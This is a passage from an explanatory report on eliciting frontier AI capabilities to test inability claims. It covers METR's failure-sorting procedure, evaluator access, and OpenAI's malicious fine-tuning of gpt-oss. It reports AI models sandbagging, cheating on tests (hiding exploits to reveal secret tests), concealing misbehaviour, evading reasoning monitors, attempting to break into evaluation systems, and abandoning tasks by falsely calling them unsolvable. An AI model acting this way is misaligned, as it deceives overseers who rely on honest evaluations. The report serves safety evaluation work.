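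The game shows that a developer can't conclude much when experts read the transcripts and notice nothing. But the game is weaker evidence about sandbagging that a model plans itself. In a commentary, Taylor and Bloom point out that such a model would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, which could make it easier to catch. It might also adapt to the testers' methods, which would make it harder to catch. One blue team and ten models, counting the practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

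For an inability claim, removing underperformance matters more than detecting it. Training on one example of the task was enough to remove the underperformance from both models. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways, and that the promising methods need deeper access to the model than outside testers often get.

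### Reading the model's reasoning

Taylor and colleagues' red team built underperformance into its models, so reading the models' written reasoning could not reveal it. Testers of real models have relied heavily on written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes having an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" that made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

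For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI again gave METR access to the raw reasoning. METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment, along with cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because, if OpenAI's monitoring picks up these faults, it would probably also pick up worse ones. That is partly because OpenAI avoids training the model on what its reasoning looks like. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

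The cheating is also evidence against sandbagging on those tasks, since a model that breaks the rules to raise its score is unlikely to be trying to lower it. The same model could still sandbag on a test of bioweapons knowledge, where a high score might lead to restrictions.

METR does not expect this reassurance to last. If later models show far fewer faults, METR may become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. *The Evaluation Differential* describes an early example, in which OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

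### The dispute over covert capabilities

The clearest public disagreement on this question concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* claims that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from the company's assessment, and puts the overall risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". One of its main reasons is that Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without signs of such goals. Anthropic adds that when its researchers trained models to be deceptive, the models were often inconsistent or readily admitted the deception.

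Anthropic acknowledges that the argument from continuity won't cover all future models. It also accepts that a model could in principle decide to do nothing suspicious for months because the consequences of getting caught would be too severe, but thinks it very unlikely that a current model would reach that point without earlier failures that gave a warning.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall conclusion. On the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its goals, however, METR records its position as "uncertain", and much of its criticism concerns elicitation:

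- Anthropic's evidence on how well the model can hide its reasoning didn't use strong methods such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. METR's preliminary results suggested that the older Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring even with its written reasoning turned off.
- In a test of doing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, Anthropic treated the score as an approximate upper bound. METR expected that further training could raise it. Anthropic later told METR that problems with the method had probably made the score too high.
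- In a test of misbehaving so rarely that testers would miss it, Anthropic itself judged the model "clearly under-elicited" and had no confidence in the result.
- Anthropic generated many of its test scenarios afresh for each run. METR thought the model could probably still tell that they were artificial.

METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which METR didn't expect to catch new abilities reliably.

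METR's criticism seems right, because "This model can't hide its goals" is itself an inability claim and needs the same elicitation as a claim that it can't hack. It is also harder to support, because a model that could hide its goals could hide that ability too. Anthropic's best reply is that its conclusion doesn't rest on these tests alone, and METR accepts the conclusion on the evidence as a whole. But METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet.

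The argument from continuity also gets weaker with each release. METR thought the differences between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might already be too large for the older model's good behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one. Small changes can add up over several releases, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessors at acting covertly. A developer that wants to keep using this argument should therefore measure each new model's covert skills after training it to do its best on them, as well as comparing it with the previous model.

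## Sorting failures and deciding when to stop

A model working at full effort, with good tools and a large budget, will still fail some tasks. The argument's sixth premise is that these remaining failures reflect real inability and that further elicitation had stopped helping. To support this premise, testers have to read the failed runs, work out what caused each failure, fix what they can, and decide when to stop.

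In March 2024, METR published guidelines with a procedure for estimating what a model could reach with a moderate amount of further work, without testers having to do all of that work first. Most of the procedure therefore involves separating failures that a little more work would fix from those it might not.

### METR's procedure

Testers begin with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. They also give it the best scaffold available, with at least a command line, room to reason in writing, and a way to manage tasks too long for its memory. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use whichever scores highest.

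They then run the model on a development set, which contains the tasks they use to improve the elicitation, and sort the model's failures into three types. They keep a separate test set for the final measurement.

| Type of failure | Meaning | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | The model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Correct every case |
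| Real | No obvious fix, and the model may not easily learn the skill | The model misunderstands a tricky technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after a good-faith effort on the development set |
| Trade-off | Easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Correct it like a spurious failure, or improve it on the development set and leave what remains |

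The testers look for the most important causes of failure, repair them, and run the development tasks again. They repeat this until they have fixed or patched over all the spurious failures and one of two further conditions holds:

- they have addressed all major types of failure, or
- they have addressed the top five causes of failure but found that new types emerge once they fix these.

Under the second condition, testers can stop while they are still making progress. New types of failure may appear because the model now gets further into the task, and the sixth repair might help as much as the fifth. The condition keeps the work finite, and METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish within a month. But a developer that stops under this condition can't also say that more effort had stopped helping. Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until returns diminish, which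 fits the sixth premise better.

Next, the testers run the test set. For each spurious failure, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. For every other failure, they explain the cause in writing so that a third party can check the sorting against the transcripts.

Testers also look for warning signs. A low success rate on fairly easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the testers fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks. METR then recommends trying a less closely fitted agent, which might do better on the test set. Scores that vary widely on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean something sometimes crashes. If excluding and redoing runs significantly lowers the total score, METR regards that as evidence of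 gaming.

Finally, the testers write a report and state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, meaning that they don't think another team is likely to beat their test score by much. They also state that they believe any safety margin they used is sufficient.

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation using them, or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are distinct and respond to elicitation as expected. Some of the distinctions in its lists are so fine that two careful testers could easily disagree about them. For example, a failure is spurious if the model gives up on a task with plenty of budget left, but a trade-off if it gives up too easily on one approach.

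### One hundred failed runs

In an invented example, a developer runs a model once on each of 200 hacking tasks and has set its threshold at 70%. The model passes 100 and fails 100. The testers read the failed runs and sort them:

- 30 failures are spurious. The model refused 14 tasks, the server was down for 10, and in 6 the scoring program rejected the right answer.
- 20 are trade-offs. In 12, the model spent its budget on needless checks, and in 8 the browsing tool couldn't display one particular website.
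- 50 are real. The model misread the code or never found the flaw.

| Treatment | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave every failure as it is | 100 | 50% |
| Correct the 6 scoring errors, then fix and rerun the other 24 spurious failures | about 120 | about 60% |
| Count all spurious failures as successes | 130 | 65% |
| Count spurious failures and trade-offs as successes | 150 | 75% |

The second row assumes that the reruns succeed as often as the unspoiled runs did (106 of 176, or about 60%). METR's guidelines permit every treatment except the first. The inability claim holds under the second and third treatments but not the fourth.

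Counting a failure as a success is easy, but it can overstate what the model can do. The six scoring errors should count as successes because the model had found the answer. The 14 refusals are less clear, because the model stopped before showing any skill. If those were the hardest tasks in the set, the model might have failed them all, and counting them as successes would inflate its score by 7 points. Overstating capability is the safer error for an inability claim, but it could lead a developer to put heavy safeguards on a model that doesn't need them.

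Reruns can also raise the score too much. Testers mostly look for reasons to discount failed runs, so they may rerun an unlucky failure but keep a lucky pass. If they also reran the 50 real failures, and the model had a 20% chance of passing each one, it would gain another 10 passes on average without being any more capable.

The opposite error, classifying spurious failures as real, is more dangerous. Suppose that in 25 of the 50 "real" failures, the model had a suitable tool but never used it because it kept using the same one or two others. METR lists this kind of failure as spurious. Counting those 25 runs and the other 30 spurious failures as successes would raise the score to 77.5%, above the threshold.

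A developer can deal with much of this by publishing the score under each treatment of the failures. If even the highest score stays below the threshold, disagreements about individual runs matter little. Otherwise, the claim depends on the judgement of whoever sorted the failures, and outsiders should read the disputed runs.

### Reading the transcripts

Researchers who follow the AI Security Institute's elicitation checklist establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and keep test data out of development work. They fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools appropriately, and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report negative results, which are valuable for the sixth premise because a reader can't judge whether effort had stopped helping without knowing what the testers tried.

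Ten governments and comparable bodies, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, have since agreed on similar advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final measurement. The advice mainly covers tests simpler than those for agents, but many of the practices carry over to agent tests.

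This split can leave very few tasks for the result that matters. With 40 tasks, the final set would have 8 to 12. A model that failed all 12 could still have a success rate of up to about 22% on tasks of that kind, at 95% confidence. The split percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a developer with few tasks should probably write more tasks before making an inability claim.

Transcripts can show that a low score reflects refusals rather than failed attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* covers 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 hacking tasks. About 30% of one model's runs were roughly 800 messages long, but 95% of the model's messages in those runs were refusals, typically sent through the tool for submitting answers. The institute concluded that it couldn't comment on whether the model could solve tasks the model had never attempted.

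Other models worked for a while and then stopped, claiming that the task was impossible or asking the user for help. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the researchers had set it to high. These faults would be easy to miss in a table of pass rates. AISI didn't rerun the tasks with these faults fixed, so the study doesn't show how much higher the models could have scored.

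Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe how to do this kind of reading at scale. They advise testers to sample runs that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. In their worked example, a model had done unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges. A search for words such as "sorry" found some refusals but missed others, so they had a language model sort each run into one of four categories:

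- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the model objects but still makes progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it never attempts the task

The language model's labels were 99% accurate on a validation set of 400 samples. Testers could then rerun the tasks that a model had refused.

While checking the labels, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some models abandoned a task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was faulty. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal. That seems reasonable for finding runs that need another look, but a model that calls a task unsolvable may be stuck. The 99% accuracy shows that the language model applied the definition well, but not whether a model that gave up was unwilling or unable. Testers need to know which it was before they call the failure spurious.

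### When cheating decides the result

Runs in which the model cheats are even harder to classify. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI tested for cheating on hacking tasks attempted it at least some of the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to make sure cheating hasn't inflated its published scores. This guards against overestimating a model, but the main risk for an inability claim is underestimating it.

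In one case, AISI accidentally misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside service. Its failure on the task was spurious under METR's scheme, because a bug in the task caused it. The attempted break-in didn't succeed, but it is probably better evidence of the model's hacking skill than its score of zero on the task.

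METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a capability estimate can depend on how runs are classified. METR's estimates of Sol's time horizon, all based on the same transcripts, ranged from 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures to more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. None of these estimates was robust. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. For example, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

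Each treatment has a flaw. Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which the runs don't show. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for software engineering when it had found a way around the test, though that skill could still matter a lot if the risk model is about hacking. Dropping the runs, which gave 71 hours, left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more.

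For an inability claim, 11.3 hours is the least cautious figure, so a developer shouldn't rely on it just because it follows the usual rule. It is better to close the loophole and rerun the task, as METR's 2024 guidelines allow when the task has a clear bug. This could take several rounds, since a model that loses one shortcut may find another. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might also help.

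### The limit of the model or the limit of the team

Even if testers sort every failure correctly, they can only stop when nothing else they try improves the score. They then have to infer that nobody else could improve it much. Diminishing returns are weak evidence for this, because returns also diminish when a team runs out of good ideas. Scores can also plateau as compute increases because the scaffold stops the model from using a larger budget.

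Suppose each new idea has a 5% chance of producing a large gain. A team that tries 20 ideas will find no large gain about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and may sincerely report that the model has reached its limit. Outsiders who try 100 ideas will find at least one large gain more than 99% of the time, even if their ideas are no better than the team's. Both figures assume that the ideas succeed or fail independently.

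METR acknowledges in a footnote to its declaration that if another team tried 100 different strategies, one of them might bring a large gain within a week. It doesn't ask testers to rule this out, only to vouch that no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. This is a fair request, but a poorly informed team can sign the declaration more easily than a well-informed one.

Sorting failures can miss ways to improve a model's performance. METR warns that its procedure may underestimate a model if some easily fixed limitation never shows up as a specific failure. A transcript shows where the model's chosen approach went wrong, but not a much better approach that neither the model nor the testers thought of. GPT-4 Turbo's failures on buffer overflows would have been difficult to explain run by run, and most of them persisted until a different team used a new scaffold.

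One way to test the elicitation team is to give it a model whose ability someone else knows. METR suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model and checking that the lock doesn't affect the final score. If the team falls well short of the known score, a plateau in its results on the model being evaluated should be treated as weak evidence that the model can't do better.

METR also suggests using a second team, but only to check the declarations afterward. For an inability claim, the second team should work before release, while its result can still change the decision. It should have different experience from the first team and a reward for beating the first team's score. It should develop its methods only on the development set, since a gain from tuning on the test tasks wouldn't show that the first team had missed anything. After first working alone, it could read the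 first team's transcripts and try again, because a real attacker might also build on published results.

Evaluators can also compare two teams' results to estimate roughly how many improvements both missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first team finds 10 changes that help, the second finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it seems to find about 40% of all the helpful changes. If its 8 changes are 40% of the total, there are about 20. The two teams have found 14 between them, so they have missed about 6. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy changes, and it doesn't show how much the missing changes would help. But if the two lists barely overlap, neither team should claim that it has run out of improvements.

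## The people, incentives and time behind the testing

Two teams can give a model the same tools and token budget and still report different limits, because one had better ideas, more time or more reason to keep looking. The argument's seventh premise is that the testers had the skill, time and motive to succeed, but published reports rarely let readers check this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on how fully they described the testing, from 0 to 2 on each point. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. A low score means that outsiders can't tell whether the testing was good or bad.

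### Three kinds of skill

Elicitation needs subject expertise, agent engineering and experience training models. In the invented web server task, a security specialist can see that a crash at a particular memory address is nearly a solution. An agent engineer notices that the debugging tool cuts off long output, so the address never reaches the model. Someone who trains models can turn a few expert transcripts into useful training data, and can tell when the training has damaged the model.

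A team of security specialists might read every transcript and conclude that the model doesn't understand memory layout, without suspecting that the tool was at fault. A team of engineers would probably fix the tool, but might mistake a near miss for a hopeless failure and stop there.

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking, had this kind of trouble in two contests in March 2025. Its version of Claude Code solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest and 5 of 62 in the second, where another team's agent solved 20. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, attribute the drop to the harness, which Palisade hadn't designed to interact with other machines. About two thirds of the challenges in the second contest required such interaction.

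The harness may not explain the whole difference. About 21 of the challenges didn't need another machine, and Palisade's agent solved at most five of those. Teams also entered agents they had designed themselves, which may have used different models. But the people who scored 5 of 62 had scored 19 of 20 a week earlier, so a team's good record on one kind of task is weak evidence that it can elicit good performance on another.

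A team without a biologist can't reliably tell a working biology protocol from one that only looks plausible, so it can't write good demonstrations or pick the best of several answers. Biologists without an engineer can judge the protocols but may struggle to operate the model and its tools. The expert teams that tested Mythos 5.2 had operational problems with the product and its tools, which may have lowered their scores.

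Outside testers also need to know the particular model they are testing. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year or so, recommends that they regularly discuss which elicitation techniques work with the developer's own evaluators, both before and during testing. Without these discussions, an outside team may spend its first week rediscovering a setting that the developer's staff already use.

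### The developer's interest in a low score

A developer can usually release a model sooner and with cheaper safeguards if the model stays below a threshold. Staufer and colleagues warn that companies being evaluated have strong incentives to game audits and influence the reports.

Incentives can affect testing even when nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a team finishes its planned tests on Friday, the launch is on Monday, and someone suggests a new scaffold that would take a week to build. If the model scored below the threshold, the team has a strong incentive to write its report without building the scaffold. If the model had instead done badly on a benchmark the company wanted to advertise, the team would probably build it. OpenAI did much the same after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3.

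This incentive is probably weaker in cybersecurity than in biological weapons, because developers can sell hacking skill to defenders but have no legitimate customer for the most dangerous biological weapons skills.

A developer could give the testing to a separate team that doesn't report to the people launching the model. That would help with the Friday problem, but the testers may still own shares that gain value from a smooth launch. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The same reasoning counts against relying on employees alone.

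A developer could also pay staff for finding capability, for instance with a bonus for each additional task the model solves using their methods. It should pay only for gains on tasks the team hasn't used for development, and have someone else confirm those gains. Otherwise the bonus would reward testers for overfitting or for overlooking a model that cheats.

Publishing negative results also lets outsiders suggest methods that the team missed. Palisade published its poor scores along with the likely cause, which helps readers avoid mistaking 5 out of 62 for the model's limit. Before AISI receives a model, it writes down its methods, scoring rules and the headline claims it expects to make, a form of preregistration that makes it harder to drop an inconvenient test later. AISI needs the model to develop the final prompts and tools, so much of the elicitation still has to happen under time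 pressure.

### What a prize can buy

Petrov and Volkov propose a more open remedy, which is to offer a prize to whoever gets the best performance from a model. Their two contests were capture-the-flag competitions, where each challenge hides a secret string like the one in the web server task.

The first event lasted 48 hours and had a prize pool of $7,500. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. The second was a much larger annual event, with 8,129 human teams registered.

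| Agent | First contest (of 20) | Second contest (of 62) | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | About 500 hours |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 5 | Ordinary product with a prompt for these contests |
| Imperturbable | 19 | Did not enter | 17 hours |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 2 | Taken from earlier work |

Palisade used React&Plan to set the difficulty of the first contest, aiming for challenges that AI would solve about half the time. If it had reported only that agent's result, it would have put AI's solve rate at 70%, although four of the seven agents reached 95%.

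Crowdsourcing, which Petrov and Volkov credit for this, is only part of the explanation, because one of the four was Palisade's own barely modified copy of Claude Code. In the first contest, a second approach was enough, and it didn't have to come from an outsider. The second contest is better evidence that outsiders help, since CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. A contest is useful partly because nobody has to guess beforehand which team will do best. CAI's team wouldn't always have been the right one to hire, since CAI came last of five scaffolds in the later comparison by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

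The prize was small for the work involved. If CAI's team had won all of it, the team would have earned $15 an hour for its 500 hours. That may be why few outside teams took part, with five entering the first contest and one entering the second. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though another start-up volunteered.

A developer can't hold a public contest on making a pathogen, and it may not want to give strangers an unreleased model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, but it could run a private contest for vetted teams. It could also hold a public contest on its previous model, using harmless hacking tasks, and compare the best entry with the score its own staff got from that model. The gap would be a recent estimate of how much capability its staff tend to miss.

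### Ten days with o1-preview

In 2024, METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and couldn't confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model seemed to reason and plan well. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised its performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

These are the signs of a test that ended too early. If a few days of work bring large gains, another few days might bring more. METR rightly declined to state a bound. A developer could not have used the same scores to support an inability claim, however low they were.

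Another case suggests that elicitation can take weeks. Researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking challenges. Petrov, Volkov and two colleagues reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of elicitation. A team with only ten days might have reached a much lower rate.

AISI's plan divides testing into three tiers, and the more worrying the results of one tier, the more reason to go on to the next:

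- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. AISI has low confidence that they find the most advanced capabilities.
- Standard tests add elicitation by hand for the particular model and some work by experts. They take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests include full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people. They can take several weeks.

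This is efficient if the automated tests reliably give a warning, but AISI acknowledges that it doesn't know how often they miss something. A poorly elicited score in the first tier could therefore stop testers from starting the work that would have corrected it. AISI also thought it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit as much capability as a well-motivated actor could.

### Months cut to days

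In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and staff and outside groups had recently had just days for testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless".

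When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated *Preparedness Framework*. Automation could explain some of the change, since a computer can now run tests in hours that once took people weeks, but it mostly speeds up measurement. People still have to read the failures, build a new tool and try again. A policy document can't show whether they had time to do that for a particular model.

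Short testing periods continued into 2026. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which may have been enough to observe how the model tends to behave, but hardly enough to find the limits of what it can do.

Testers usually gain time by starting on an earlier version of the model. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models that are similar to the one due for release, though it says that how to define "similar" is an open question. The dispute over o1's checkpoints was about the same question.

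### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside groups often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late to catch harm from models a company already uses internally, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Evaluators working inside the company from an early stage would also have more time for elicitation, because they could learn how a model behaves months before its launch.

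Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in such evaluators in September 2026, after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

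Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risk, and METR can publicly object to redactions.

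Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic pays for that work and also runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The objection is sensible, because an evaluator that fears losing a larger contract has the same incentive as the developer to stop looking for capabilities.

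METR was already working with Anthropic's internal data when these promises became public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the project and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this project was separate from the September commitment, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

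The project still shows that evaluators with access can reach a different conclusion from the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's staff had looked at much the same evidence and been more confident.

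Readers can't judge for themselves who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions mean the public must now rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is competent and independent.

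### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own oversight, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
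- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a second assessment of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

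Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. This hurts elicitation, because an engineer's casual remark about an unusually effective prompt might save assessors a week of work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to more of its staff.

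Even if an employee shares something useful, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

For inability claims, what the assessments cover matters more than the assessors' access to messages. OpenAI's first phase covers alignment and safeguards. Apollo's work could help show whether a model is sandbagging, but none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI's scores for dangerous skills are close to the highest the model could achieve. At Anthropic, SecureBio's review comes closest to such a check, but SecureBio has the lowest of the company's three levels of access.

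| Outside work | Time | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| METR on o1-preview, 2024 | About 10 days | What can the model do? |
| Apollo on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 3 days | How does it tend to behave? |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks | How much is AI speeding up research? |
| Transluce at OpenAI, planned | 6 weeks | Are the alignment tests good enough? |
| Apollo at OpenAI, planned | 4 months | Do models subvert oversight? |

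Outsiders are getting more time, but so far mostly for questions other than elicitation, and there may be too few of them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab, because they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. METR's earlier pilot was spread even more thinly, since its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the riskiest internal uses of AI at four developers in a one-month assessment window.

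### A small team against everyone else

Testers have advantages that most of the public will never have. AISI asks developers for a helpful-only version of the model, a way to switch off safeguards, and access to fine-tuning. Embedded evaluators may also see the model's raw reasoning and the developer's notes on what has worked. One of these can help testers more than months of effort, as Astra's exploit scores under looser safeguards suggest.

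After a model's release, the public can bring more people and more time to elicitation than a testing team can. Suppose six testers work full time for two weeks, or 480 hours. After release, 1,000 hobbyists each spend one hour a week on the same kind of task for six months, or 26,000 hours, about 54 times as many. Most of those hours will repeat what somebody else has tried, but once one hobbyist finds a better scaffold and publishes it, everyone can use it.

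Testers can therefore be well ahead of the public on the day of release and behind six months later. How far behind depends on how much the public's discoveries add to what the testers' special access already gave them. A new trick for avoiding refusals would not raise a score from a helpful-only model, but a new way to manage memory over a long attack might raise it a great deal.

AISI suggests testing again when other people publish new agent frameworks or elicitation methods, and when the developer adds tools or opens a fine-tuning service. Retesting can keep an inability claim about a hosted model current if somebody has the job of watching for such changes and the authority to reopen the assessment. When a developer publishes the weights, the public can fine-tune the model and remove its refusals just as the testers can, so the testers' main remaining advantage is that they started earlier.

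## A full worked case: OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss and its outside review

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of the language models gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone may download and modify them, and the larger one runs on a single high-end AI chip. Because users can train away refusals and the weights can't be recalled, OpenAI needed an inability claim that also covered modified versions. It claimed that an attacker who fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b still wouldn't bring the model up to OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

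*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this claim. The team acted as an attacker would and trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in both fields, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. Developers of other open models had recently reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but those refusal rates are little evidence of how a retrained version would behave.

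### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The assumed attacker knows machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect training data on dangerous subjects, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker lacks the expertise or computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

This attacker is far more skilled than the novice in the biology threshold, which makes sense because novices could download the attacker's version.

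The upper limit on the attacker is less clear. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. In the hacking study by Wei and colleagues, eight hours on one H100 cost less than $36. At that price, the whole training run would cost at most about $9.5 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker at the top of OpenAI's range could therefore pay for the computing, and would lack only the expertise, the data and the money for failed experiments.

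### Training the model for biology

The team first used an extra round of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For biology, the team then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. The training data included public question sets and material OpenAI had built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team also made a set of protocols with deliberate errors for it to find.

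The table combines the expert baselines and results from the paper and the model card.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
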